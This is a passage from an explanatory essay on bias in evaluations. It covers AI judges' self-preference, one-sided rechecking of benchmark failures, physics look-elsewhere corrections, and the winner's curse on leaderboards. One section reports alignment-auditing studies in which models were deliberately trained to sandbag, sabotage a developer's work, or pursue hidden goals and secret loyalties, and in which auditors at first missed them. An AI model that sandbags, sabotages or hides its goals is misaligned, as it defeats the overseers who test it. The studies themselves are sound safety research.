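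An AI judge may favour its own answers because it recognises its style, or because it repeats its mistakes when judging. A model that has learned a false medical claim will write it in an answer and then approve it as a judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often the judge favours a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess above that baseline as self-preference. Similarly, in the study of self- and other-labels, most judges gave their own work higher scores in blind marking, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the work and the severity of each judge.

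The cause hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants a fair score, because shared mistakes distort the result as much as a model's bias toward its own answers would. The remedy is to keep models from judging their own answers, or to average the verdicts of judges from several developers. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also recommends averaging, and suggests scrambling all metadata, since even a file name that hints at the author shifts scores a little. These five studies tested model judges. *Same Text, Different Filename* suggests that people may have similar biases, but that needs a separate test.

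### Rechecking only the failures

The answer key can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. It first seemed to have missed several more, but when the researchers consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each time, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. After the final runs, the researchers also found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen.

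Rechecking only a model's failures can make its final score too high, even if each correction is sound. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and the answer key is wrong on ten. On those ten tasks, the model gives seven correct answers that are marked wrong, makes the same mistake as the key on two and passes, and makes a different mistake on one and fails. It also solves 70 of the 90 tasks with a correct key. Its true score is 77, but it receives 72. An evaluator who rechecks only the failures finds the seven correct answers and raises the score to 79. Rechecking the passes too would reveal the two wrong answers and lower the score to 77.

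In general, if F is the number of correct answers marked wrong, P the number of wrong answers marked right and n the number of tasks, then

true score = reported score + (F − P)/n

A grader can wrongly fail F of n answers and wrongly pass P others. Rechecking only the failures adds F/n to the score but never subtracts P/n, so the score can only go up. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the reported score was right and the recheck makes it less accurate.

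P is probably small in TheoPhysEval, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. But it need not be zero, because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, and an expert and an agent could have made the same mistake. False passes are a bigger risk in multiple-choice tests, where a wrong answer can easily match a wrong key. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the test Humanity's Last Exam, warns that faulty questions can penalise valid answers or reward wrong answers that match the key.

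Evaluators concentrate on failures because wrong labels are more common there. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. About 11% of the labels in its 50,000-image validation set were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one family had missed, 61% were mislabelled. A reviewer looking for bad labels would therefore find them more than five times as fast among those failures as in a random sample.

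In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an even higher rate of faults in physics tests. On four benchmarks, physicists reviewed all 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, but none of the 252 it had passed. They attributed 143 of the failures to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to grading mistakes and only 12 to the model.

The team then dropped the faulty questions, which also raises scores if reviewers check only the failed questions for faults. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 104 of 202 questions within five attempts. Removing the 86 failed questions that the reviewers judged faulty raises that pass rate from 51% to 90% without regrading any answers. Ansari and colleagues reran the model on the remaining 116 questions rather than just recalculating the old scores, and its average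 score was 78.7%, up from 47.3% on the full set. However, the test still included any faulty questions among the 104 that the model had passed.

On two other benchmarks, the same team audited questions whether or not the model had passed them. One was CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and other condensed matter. The reviewers found faults in 30 questions and repaired 29, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. So scores can rise a lot even when the check is even-handed, and the original tests did understate what the model could do. It is still unknown how much the one-sided checks added to scores on the other four benchmarks.

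A symmetric check treats passes and failures alike. Reviewers work from the question and do not know whether the model passed. If the model's answer differs from the answer key, they see both answers unlabeled and in random order. Ansari and colleagues moved toward this by asking the reviewers of CMT-Benchmark to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. Reviewers on the four one-sided benchmarks saw the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI. The judgments were difficult. When two people reviewed the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time.

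If checking every result is impractical, evaluators can check all the failures and a random sample of the passes. In a sample of 50 passes, two false ones would suggest that about 4% of all passes are false, and the evaluator can subtract that share from the pass count. If the sample contains no false passes, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. When comparing models, evaluators should also avoid choosing which questions to check based on one model's failures, because this finds the answer-key errors that lower that model's score but misses those that lower only the other models' scores.

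### Planting known faults

Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring a result, but it does not show how well they find problems. An organiser can test this by salting, which means slipping transcripts with known faults into a reviewer's pile and counting how many the reviewer catches. AI researchers have tried a larger version, called an auditing game, in which they plant a fault in a whole model and ask auditors to find it.

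Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of human researchers to discover the goal. People can attempt this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described giving the same challenge to an AI agent, which can repeat it from scratch any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. It found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the goal.

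Researchers can use a repeatable game to measure how much each kind of access helps, but the result depends on the planted fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent that could only chat with a model named the behaviour in at least one of its ten guesses 35.5% of the time. With the best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts, the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time. That tool exposed more than 80% of the behaviours that the researchers had instilled with written descriptions, but helped much less with those instilled with example conversations. Interpretability tools, which were very valuable in Anthropic's game, did less well here than the best prompting tools.

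The UK AI Security Institute ran a game closer to a physics-style blind test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two "sandbagged", meaning they performed below their real ability on some tests. The other three did not, though two of these had harmless quirks meant to look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made the models. A referee enforced the rules, and any blue team member who thought they had seen forbidden information had to say so.

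In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. The organisers did not reveal this result before the second phase. In that phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Including innocent models let the organisers see how readily the blue team raised false alarms.

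Auditors did better when the faults were less subtle. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave an Anthropic researcher three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated auditor first produced about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher, who does similar audits before real releases, had two hours and identified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because a few incriminating transcripts were lost among thousands that were merely odd.

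Planting faults in a model lets developers estimate what share of problems an audit misses, which an ordinary audit cannot show. But these tests use few faults, so the estimates are imprecise. An auditor who finds seven of ten planted faults could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the estimate applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones. Auditors in these tests also know that there is probably something to find. LIGO's scientists did not know whether anyone had planted a signal, and AI developers could copy this by occasionally including a doctored model in a routine audit without telling the auditors.

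### A blind comparison of two models

Evaluators could combine these methods. Suppose an independent organisation wants to compare two coding agents on 330 tasks. It sets aside 30 for practice, and each agent attempts the other 300 three times, which produces 1,800 transcripts.

1. Engineers debug the harness on the practice tasks, with names and scores in full view. They then freeze it, together with written rules for crashes, cheating and broken tasks.
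2. A key-holder, who works for neither developer and does no scoring, runs both models on the 300 tasks and locks away the names and automatic test results.
3. The key-holder gives each transcript a random code, removes names, costs and other clues, and mixes in 90 transcripts whose correct verdicts are already known. These come from the practice tasks, which the reviewers have not seen.
4. Two reviewers apply the rules to each transcript separately, and a third settles disagreements. Nobody sees a total. If reviewers find that a task is broken, they drop it for both models.
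5. An analyst receives the results with the two models' labels shuffled task by task, and writes all the code that will calculate the final comparison.
6. Both developers see the harness, the rules and the shuffled results, and may object. The organisation answers every objection in writing.
7. A panel with no members from either developer or the scoring team examines the frozen code and how the reviewers did on the planted transcripts. If the panel agrees unanimously to unblind, the key-holder runs the code with the true labels.
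8. The organisation publishes the result whoever wins. If it later finds a mistake, it publishes the corrected figure beside the blind one.

Reading 1,890 transcripts twice would take a long time, since a single attempt at a coding task can run to many pages. A model could read them first and flag the suspicious ones, but people would also have to read a random sample of the ones it cleared, or the check would become one-sided again. Treutlein and colleagues' experience is another reason for people to read individual transcripts instead of relying on averages.

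The random codes partly answer Klein and Roodman's doubt that blinding can work where people judge events one at a time. A reviewer who marks an attempt as cheating knows this will lower a model's score, but not which model's. The codes protect the comparison between the models better than they protect each model's absolute score. Strict reviewers lower both scores, which hardly affects the comparison but could decide whether a model stays below a safety threshold. The codes also don't make the rules neutral. If one model cheats far more often than the other, the rule on cheating may determine which scores higher, even if the reviewers apply it fairly.

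Reviewers may also recognise a model by its favourite phrases. The key-holder can hide the model's commentary and show only its code, unless reviewers need the commentary to detect cheating. Asking another model to rewrite everything in a uniform style is riskier, because the rewriting could introduce or remove errors. To test the blinding, the key-holder can ask reviewers afterwards which model they think produced each transcript. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked. Random guessing would get 60 or more right out of 100 only about 3% of the time, so such a score suggests that reviewers could often tell which model they were scoring. Readers should be told about that result, although it does not prove that the reviewers were biased.

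Blinding makes debugging harder. Some faults are visible in a single transcript. For instance, in TheoPhysEval, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer to one problem because it repeatedly hit its output limit, though it solved the same problem in a run without web search. Reviewers can decide how to treat that without knowing the model's name or total score. But if the harness mishandles one model's way of calling tools, the clearest sign may be a strangely low score for that model, and shuffled labels would hide that from the analyst. The practice tasks should expose most such faults. For the rest, the key-holder could raise an alarm, without naming the model, if either model crashes unusually often or scores outside a range agreed beforehand. The engineers would then have to apply any fix to both models and run both again. If they can't find the fault without seeing more, the panel can reveal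 part of the result, as KTeV did with its hidden sign, and record that it did so.

Blinding is hardest when developers score their own models. They know which model they are testing, often want a particular answer, and decide when to look at the results and whether to publish them. If they are testing only one model, there are no labels to shuffle, though they could mix its transcripts with those of older models and competitors' models. It would help more if an outsider held the key that matches transcripts to models, provided that the outsider is free to report the result.

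METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far current arrangements are from that. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. According to METR, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and it did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A key-holder in that position could hide names from reviewers but could not promise that an unwelcome result would be published. To make that promise possible, the developer would have to give up its veto before the key-holder ran the first task.

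## How physicists correct for searching in many places

Blinding stops analysts from steering towards a result, but chance can still mislead them. Suppose a physicist fixes every cut in advance and then looks for a new particle at a thousand well-separated masses. At least one of them will probably show a three-sigma bump, even if no new particle exists. Reporting that bump as though nobody had looked at the other masses overstates the evidence. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and they can often calculate its size, unlike the size of an analyst's bias.

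### Local and global p-values

Many of the particles physicists look for would decay almost immediately into something a detector can record, such as two photons. Physicists use the photons' energies and directions to calculate the mass of whatever produced them, then plot how many pairs they found at each mass. Ordinary processes produce a smooth curve, and a new particle would add a bump at its mass.

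If theory predicts a particle's mass, physicists can test for a bump only at that mass, and the p-value needs no correction. Usually they don't know the mass, so they test every mass in a range and report the strongest bump. The local p-value is the probability that background alone would produce a bump at least that strong at that mass. The global p-value is the probability that background alone would produce one at least that strong anywhere in the range. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

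The calculation is simple if the search consists of n independent tests. Each test has a probability of 1 − p of staying quiet, so all of them stay quiet with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, and

global p = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the Šidák formula. For a three-sigma bump, p is 0.135%, and with 100 independent tests the global p-value is 12.6%. The Bonferroni bound is even simpler:

global p ≤ np

Here the bound is 13.5%. It holds whether or not the tests are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

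In Symmetry's *New discovery?*, the physicist Bob Cousins warns that 800 broad searches are likely to turn up at least one impressive three-sigma bump by chance. If each search counts as a single independent test, the Šidák formula gives a probability of about 66%. A broad search contains many tests, so the real probability is higher.

Both formulas overcorrect when tests are positively correlated, as tests at neighbouring masses nearly always are. A detector measures mass imprecisely, so the bump from a new particle would spread over a range of masses. Tests at two neighbouring masses therefore use mostly the same events, and a chance excess in one will usually appear in the other. The second test adds little risk of a false alarm, but both formulas count it as a full separate test. Choudalakis points out in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter* that n perfectly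 correlated tests amount to one test, and defines an effective number of tests between 1 and n.

The Bonferroni factor can be several times too large. In their review *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) simulated a search that tested 350 closely spaced masses over a range 50 times as wide as the expected bump. For a bump of about 3.2 sigma, the Bonferroni bound multiplies the local p-value by 350, but the simulations gave a trials factor of about 50. Testing ten times as many masses in the same range would make the Bonferroni factor ten times as large but hardly change the true trials factor.

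The trials factor also depends on the width of the bump that analysts look for, because fewer wide bumps than narrow ones fit into the range. Two teams searching the same data over the same range can therefore need different corrections if they look for bumps of different widths.

### The Gross–Vitells shortcut

Physicists can find the trials factor by simulating the background many times, searching each simulated data set, and counting how often the strongest bump exceeds the one in the real data. But background alone produces a five-sigma excess at a given mass only about once in 3.5 million tries, so measuring such small probabilities takes around ten million simulated searches. Building on work by the statistician R. B. Davies, Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, developed a method that needs about a hundred.

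At each mass m, the analyst calculates a test statistic, q(m), to measure how much better the data fit a background with a bump at m than a background alone. If the size of the bump is the only thing left to fit, q is the square of the local significance, so five sigma corresponds to q = 25. A plot of q against mass is a wiggly line.

Suppose that the highest point of the line is above some level c. Then either the line was already above c at the low end of the range, or it rose through c somewhere along the way. The probability that it rose through c at least once cannot exceed the average number of times it does so. Therefore

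global p ≤ local p + average number of upward crossings of c

Upward crossings of a high level such as 25 are too rare to count in a hundred simulations. Davies had worked out how their average number falls as the level rises, which for a bump with one free quantity is

crossings of c = crossings of c₀ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

The analyst can therefore count crossings of a low level, c₀, where nearly every simulation has several, and calculate the rest.

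Gross and Vitells tried this on a toy model with masses from 0 to 120, a background of known shape, and a bump that grows wider at higher masses. In 100 simulations of the background, q rose through the level 0.5 an average of 4.34 times. Raising the level from 0.5 to 25 divides that number by e^12.25, or about 209,000, which leaves roughly 2 crossings per 100,000 searches. Half of those crossings come from dips in the data, because their q rises at dips as well as bumps. Background alone would therefore produce a five-sigma bump somewhere in the range about once in 100,000 searches, which makes a local significance of five sigma equivalent to a global significance of about 4.3 sigma.

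For strong bumps, the trials factor has a convenient approximation:

trials factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × N × Z

where Z is the local significance and N is the effective number of independent regions in the range. In the toy model N is 5.58, which is the 4.34 crossings extrapolated down to level zero. With Z = 5, the trials factor is 1 + 1.253 × 5.58 × 5, or about 36. Multiplying the local p-value of 3 in 10 million by 36 again gives about 1 in 100,000.

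Fewer than six regions produce a factor of 36 because the analyst also chooses the exact mass within each region at which the bump looks strongest, which inflates the result further. The factor grows with Z because the mass of a stronger bump can be measured more precisely, so the range contains more distinguishable places where such a bump could be. For a three-sigma bump in the same toy model, the factor would be only about 22.

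Gross and Vitells checked their extrapolation against about a million simulations and found excellent agreement at high significance. Ananiev and Read (2022), in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, repeated the toy model with a million simulations and counted an average of 4.31 crossings. They caution that the method gives an upper bound on the trials factor. The bound is close to the true value above about three sigma but can be much too strict for weaker bumps. A coarse scan can instead make the correction too small by missing some crossings.

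Ananiev and Read propose a more precise method that still takes little computing time. They built 155 artificial data sets, each with a small excess in a different part of the mass range, and used them to calculate how strongly the significance at each mass is correlated with the significance at every other mass. A computer can then quickly generate random curves of significance against mass with the same correlations.

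The 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson shows how much the correction depends on the range searched. ATLAS and CMS are the two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. According to Grosso and colleagues, ATLAS reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global significance of 5.1 sigma for a search from 110 to 600 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), which corresponds to a trials factor of about 100. CMS's trials factor was about 12 over a narrower range, from 110 to 145 GeV.

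The penalty also applies in Bayesian statistics. Before seeing the data, Bayesians have to spread the prior probability of a particle over the whole mass range, so only a small share lies near any one mass. Under both approaches, the penalty depends mainly on how many positions in that range physicists can tell apart using the data.

### Rerunning the whole search on simulated background

The Gross–Vitells method works well for finding a bump of known shape in a single plot. For more complicated searches, physicists use pseudo-experiments, which are simulated data sets that contain only background. They run the entire search on each one, including picking out the most striking result, and record that result's local p-value. The global p-value is the share of pseudo-experiments in which this local p-value is as low as the one from the real data, or lower. Physicists don't need to work out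 how the tests are correlated, because the simulated data have the same correlations as the real data.

Choudalakis calls such a procedure a "hypertest", a test whose statistic is the smallest p-value from a set of other tests. The set must include every test the analysts would have run. If they would have looked for a wider bump or at another kind of collision after finding nothing, the computer must do the same with each simulated data set, or the global p-value will be too small.

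Physicists had already tried comparing real graphs with simulated ones by eye in the 1960s. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program called GAME, which hid a physicist's real graph among a hundred that a computer had generated from a smooth curve. The first physicist to use it picked out two of the fakes as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one. Symmetry describes a similar test at Berkeley, where visitors to the physics lounge could not tell real plots from fake ones by looking, even though some of the bumps in the real plots later turned out to be new particles.

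*Global Search for New Physics with 2.0/fb at CDF* (Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) reports one of the broadest searches of this kind. CDF was a detector at Fermilab's Tevatron collider. The team sorted more than four million collisions into 399 "final states" by which particles came out, and compared the number of collisions in each with the number established theory predicted. The largest mismatch was a final state with 690 collisions where the team expected about 818, a 4.3-sigma shortfall. Chance would produce a shortfall at least that large in a single final state about 8.5 times in a million. The probability of at least one such shortfall among 399 final states is about 0.3%, or 2.7 sigma, which the team did not consider significant.

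The CDF team also looked for bumps in 5,036 mass distributions and corrected for the search in two stages. For each distribution, it estimated how often background alone would produce a stronger bump anywhere in that distribution. It then applied the Šidák formula with n = 5,036. Running pseudo-experiments for every distribution would have taken too much computing, so the team used an approximate formula and ran them only for bumps with an estimated significance of 4.5 sigma or more. CDF's own paper describes this shortcut, although Grosso and colleagues describe CDF as running pseudo-experiments across all the distributions at once. A later CMS search, MUSiC, used pseudo-experiments for both stages, with about 100,000 for each distribution.

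One bump in CDF's search passed the team's threshold, at 5.7 sigma after the first correction and 4.1 sigma after the second. The team did not claim a new particle, because it attributed the bump to a known weakness in the simulation of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. The team also compared the shapes of 19,650 distributions with theory. After correction, 555 still differed by more than three sigma, and the team attributed most of these to the same weakness. A trials factor corrects only for chance. If the background model is wrong, pseudo-experiments based on it will repeat its systematic error.

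In another part of the search, the team looked for unusually energetic collisions. The four most striking final states all contained an electron and a muon with the same charge, which is rare. The team called this intriguing, but noted that it had spotted the pattern only after seeing the data, which made its significance hard to estimate. The planned test considered only the most striking final state. About 8% of pseudo-experiments produced a stronger excess than the one in that state, so the team did not pursue it.

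### The 750 GeV bump

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both announced an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Established theory predicts no particle at that mass. The ATLAS collaboration's *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) describes two searches of data from 2015, each designed for a particle with a different spin. The excess had a local significance of 3.9 sigma in one search and 3.8 sigma in the other, and a global significance of 2.1 sigma in both.

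The search that found the 3.9-sigma bump covered masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and particle widths of up to 10% of the mass. ATLAS generated many pseudo-experiments and let the mass, width and size of the bump vary freely in each. Background alone would produce a bump this strong at one given mass and width in about 1 in 21,000 experiments, but somewhere in the search range in about 1 in 56. The trials factor was therefore nearly 400. Letting the width vary also raised the local significance, which would have been 2.9 sigma if ATLAS had assumed a narrow particle.

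The CMS result was weaker. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), one of the theory papers that followed, reports a local significance of 2.8 to 2.9 sigma for the CMS excess and a global significance of less than 1 sigma. Adding CMS's earlier data from lower-energy collisions raised the local significance to 3.4 sigma and the global significance to 1.6 sigma.

Some theorists found the evidence more convincing. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance of the two experiments at more than three sigma and called it strong evidence for new physics. There is a reasonable argument for combining them, since two chance bumps would usually appear at different masses. A match is therefore stronger evidence than either bump alone.

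Others doubted the local significance itself. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation*, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) argued that the curve ATLAS had fitted to the background was a poor fit near the bump, because the far more numerous events at low masses had almost entirely determined its shape. With a more flexible curve, the local significance fell from 3.9 sigma to 2 sigma. But ATLAS had tested whether the data required a more complex curve and found that they did not. It had also estimated the background a second way, largely from theoretical calculations, and the two methods gave 6.8 and 6.7 expected events near 750 GeV. The choice of curve was a researcher degree of freedom, and a trials factor for mass and width would not have corrected for it.

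In August 2016, ATLAS and CMS presented about four times as much new data, and the bump did not reappear. The global significance had been a better guide than the local one. The new result does not show whether ATLAS or Davis and colleagues had the better background curve, since the bump could have been a chance fluctuation under either curve.

### What counts as "elsewhere"

The 1-in-56 chance that ATLAS calculated accounted for the range of masses and widths in a single search, but a large experiment may run hundreds of searches. In 100 independent searches with nothing to find, the probability that at least one produces a global significance of 2.1 sigma or more is over 80%.

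Grosso and colleagues distinguish three scopes for "elsewhere". In their example, a graduate student considers the mass range in one analysis, the convener of a group of searches considers every search in the group, and the laboratory's director-general could count every analysis at every experiment. A three-sigma bump that excites the student may be expected by chance among all the laboratory's analyses.

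Statistically, there is a good case for correcting for every search at a laboratory, because any of them could produce a false alarm and the most striking bump will get the attention. However, nobody can list all the tests that the laboratory's physicists have run or would have run. Correcting for all of them would also make the evidence for one particle depend on how many unrelated searches other people were conducting. And a search with a specific theoretical motivation differs from a random scan.

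In practice, physicists correct for the narrowest scope, because they can define it precisely and others can reproduce the calculation. No one formally corrects for a whole laboratory, and they rely on the demanding five-sigma rule to cover what the correction leaves out. Grosso and colleagues accept this convention but insist that analysts state which scope they used. Readers who prefer a wider scope can then judge how much further to discount the result.

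Even when physicists search a single distribution, they can disagree about how much of it to count in the correction. Before the Large Hadron Collider began its search for the Higgs boson, experiments at an earlier collider had ruled out masses below 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence. Leaving those masses out would reduce the trials factor. Grosso and colleagues would keep them in, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. By that reasoning, the look-elsewhere correction should cover every place where a bump would have led to a claim.

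Physicists don't need this correction to rule a particle out. A physicist who concludes that no particle exists at 750 GeV has tested that mass, and the conclusion doesn't depend on which other masses the search covered. Discoveries need the correction because the data determine which mass the physicist reports.

The right correction also depends on the purpose of the search. A discovery claim should have a very low chance of being false, so physicists limit the probability of even one false alarm, as the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections do. When they only want a list of leads to follow up, they can tolerate a few false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false leads on the list. To keep that rate below a limit α, such as 5%, an analyst ranks the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value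 is no more than kα/n, and keeps the first k results.

Grosso and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 50 types of collision, ten of which contained a real signal. With α at 5%, Bonferroni found an average of 3.4 of the ten signals, and Benjamini–Hochberg found 4.9. About 4% of the leads from Benjamini–Hochberg were false. But 22% of its lists contained at least one false lead, which is too many for announcing discoveries. The figure for Bonferroni was 4%.

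### Searches that learn from the data

Machine learning makes it harder to define "elsewhere." A conventional search looks for a bump of fixed shape across a range of masses, and the Gross–Vitells method in effect counts the positions where the bump could appear. Some newer searches instead train a flexible model, such as a neural network, to distinguish the real data from the expected background. The network can pick up an unexpected pattern in any combination of measurements, which is useful when nobody knows what a new particle would look like. The same flexibility lets it fit a chance fluctuation of any shape, anywhere in the data. Because the search happens during training, nobody can list the places it covered.

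The classical formulas fail here for two reasons. First, the effective number of independent regions depends on how fine a pattern the network can detect. This depends on the network's design and training, and analysts usually cannot set it directly. Second, extrapolating from a low level to a high one works only if the test statistic follows a known distribution, and these networks' scores generally do not.

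Some uses of machine learning avoid this problem. If physicists train a network to recognise a particular simulated signal, and freeze it before they look at the real data, the network cannot adapt to chance fluctuations in those data. They then need only the usual correction for scanning many masses.

For networks that do learn from the real data, Grosso and colleagues prefer pseudo-experiments where feasible. Analysts retrain the network from scratch on each simulated data set, so it has the same freedom to fit the simulated data as the real data. Establishing a five-sigma result this way would take around ten million retrainings, which is infeasible for most current models. The accuracy of the correction also depends on the simulated background.

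A method that takes less computation is to train the network on one part of the data, like the small open sample in a blind analysis, and test it on the rest. The p-value is then valid, but the search is less sensitive because each step uses only part of the data. Analysts can rotate the parts so that every event serves as test data. However, the networks then share most of their training data, which leaves a small bias in the p-values.

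Analysts can also restrict the network so that it cannot fit very fine detail. It then picks up fewer chance patterns, but it may miss a narrow signal. Pseudo-experiments take less computation with a restricted network, but they are still needed to calibrate the p-value. How much sensitivity physicists lose by splitting the data instead of running full pseudo-experiments is still an open question.

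Physicists are also searching in many places when they try several networks or settings on the same data and report the most striking result. The results are correlated, so a Bonferroni correction would be too strict. Grosso and colleagues recommend running every version on the same pseudo-experiments and reporting one global p-value for the whole set.

### What physicists should report

Grosso and colleagues offer their recommendations as a starting point for discussion among particle physicists. They want analysts to report both the local and the global p-value with every discovery claim, and to state what they scanned and why, including the ranges, the types of collision and any machine-learning setups. They would also apply the five-sigma rule to the global significance instead of the local one.

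Physicists would treat broad machine-learning searches as screening. They would follow up an anomaly with a global significance above three sigma by testing a specific hypothesis on new data, holding it to the full discovery standard. They would publish the anomaly so that others could investigate it, but would not claim a discovery from the screening alone. The screening method should also help them see why it flagged an anomaly, so that they don't waste follow-up searches on faults in the background model like those that CDF found.

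The review does not address whether non-blind analyses should receive an extra penalty. Such a penalty would be hard to calculate because pseudo-experiments can reproduce a search only if the analysts can say what they would have done with different data. Analysts who adjusted the cuts while watching a bump grow usually cannot, so the trials factor is most trustworthy when analysts fixed their choices before seeing the result.

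## Correcting AI scores for the number of models and setups tried

An AI developer who builds dozens of versions of a model and publishes the best score is much like a physicist who scans a thousand masses and reports the strongest bump. The best score usually reflects luck as well as ability, so it tends to overstate how good that version is. This bias, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of tries.

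### Meta's 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Developers saw their variants' scores privately and could release the variant they liked best without publishing the other scores.

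Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same site. To see how much ratings could differ by chance, they submitted one Cohere model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Meta had faced questions about its testing a few weeks before the study appeared, because the Llama 4 model ranked on the site was a special version optimised for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with all possible versions. Arena said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta's public version ranked only 32nd. The two versions were different models, so luck is not the obvious explanation for the lower rank.

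Arena disputed much of the study. It said that any developer could test as many variants as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that developers can't just report their highest score, because it publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison objected that Arena had not addressed the unpublished scores of the losing variants. A developer can still in effect choose its highest score by releasing the variant that earned it.

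### What luck adds to the best score

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for a fixed test, such as the 500-task programming test. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and each would solve 70% of such tasks in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by about 2 points. On average, the best score exceeds 70% by

gain = SE × √(1 − ρ) × E(k)

where SE is the standard error of one score, k is the number of variants, and ρ is the correlation between their chance errors. E(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws it is about 2.0, so if the errors are independent, the best variant gains about 4 points by luck and reports 74%.

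The scores of the 27 variants are unlikely to be independent, because all the variants take the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happen to suit this family of models, all the scores rise together. Choosing the highest score benefits only from luck that differs between variants, so with a correlation of 0.9, the gain falls to about 1.3 points.

| Variants tried | Average gain if errors are independent | Average gain if errors correlate at 0.9 |
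|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. Trying four variants gives about half the gain of trying 27, and going from 27 to 100 adds only a point even if the errors are independent.

Real variants also differ in ability, so choosing the top scorer selects for ability as well as luck. If true ability and independent luck each vary by about 2 points, the top score among 27 variants will be nearly 6 points above the family's average, and about half of that lead will be real. Arena argued similarly in its reply that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair defence of private testing, but the winning score still exaggerates how much better the chosen model is.

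On Arena, the errors of different variants should be largely independent, because each variant receives its own prompts and voters. The margin of error on Cohere's two identical submissions was about 21 rating points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical models would gain a little over 20 points. Arena estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report larger but inconsistent gains from their simulations, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores would spread, and the formula above supports this objection.

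Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. This does not rebut the study, because a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this kind of error.

The luck disappears if the chosen model is tested again on fresh data and scored only on that. Arena keeps collecting votes after a release. Its current policy, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have arrived. But if the earlier votes stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones removes only about 40% of the luck. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks has no fresh tasks to use, so the inflated score stays on the leaderboard.

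### When the number of tries is secret

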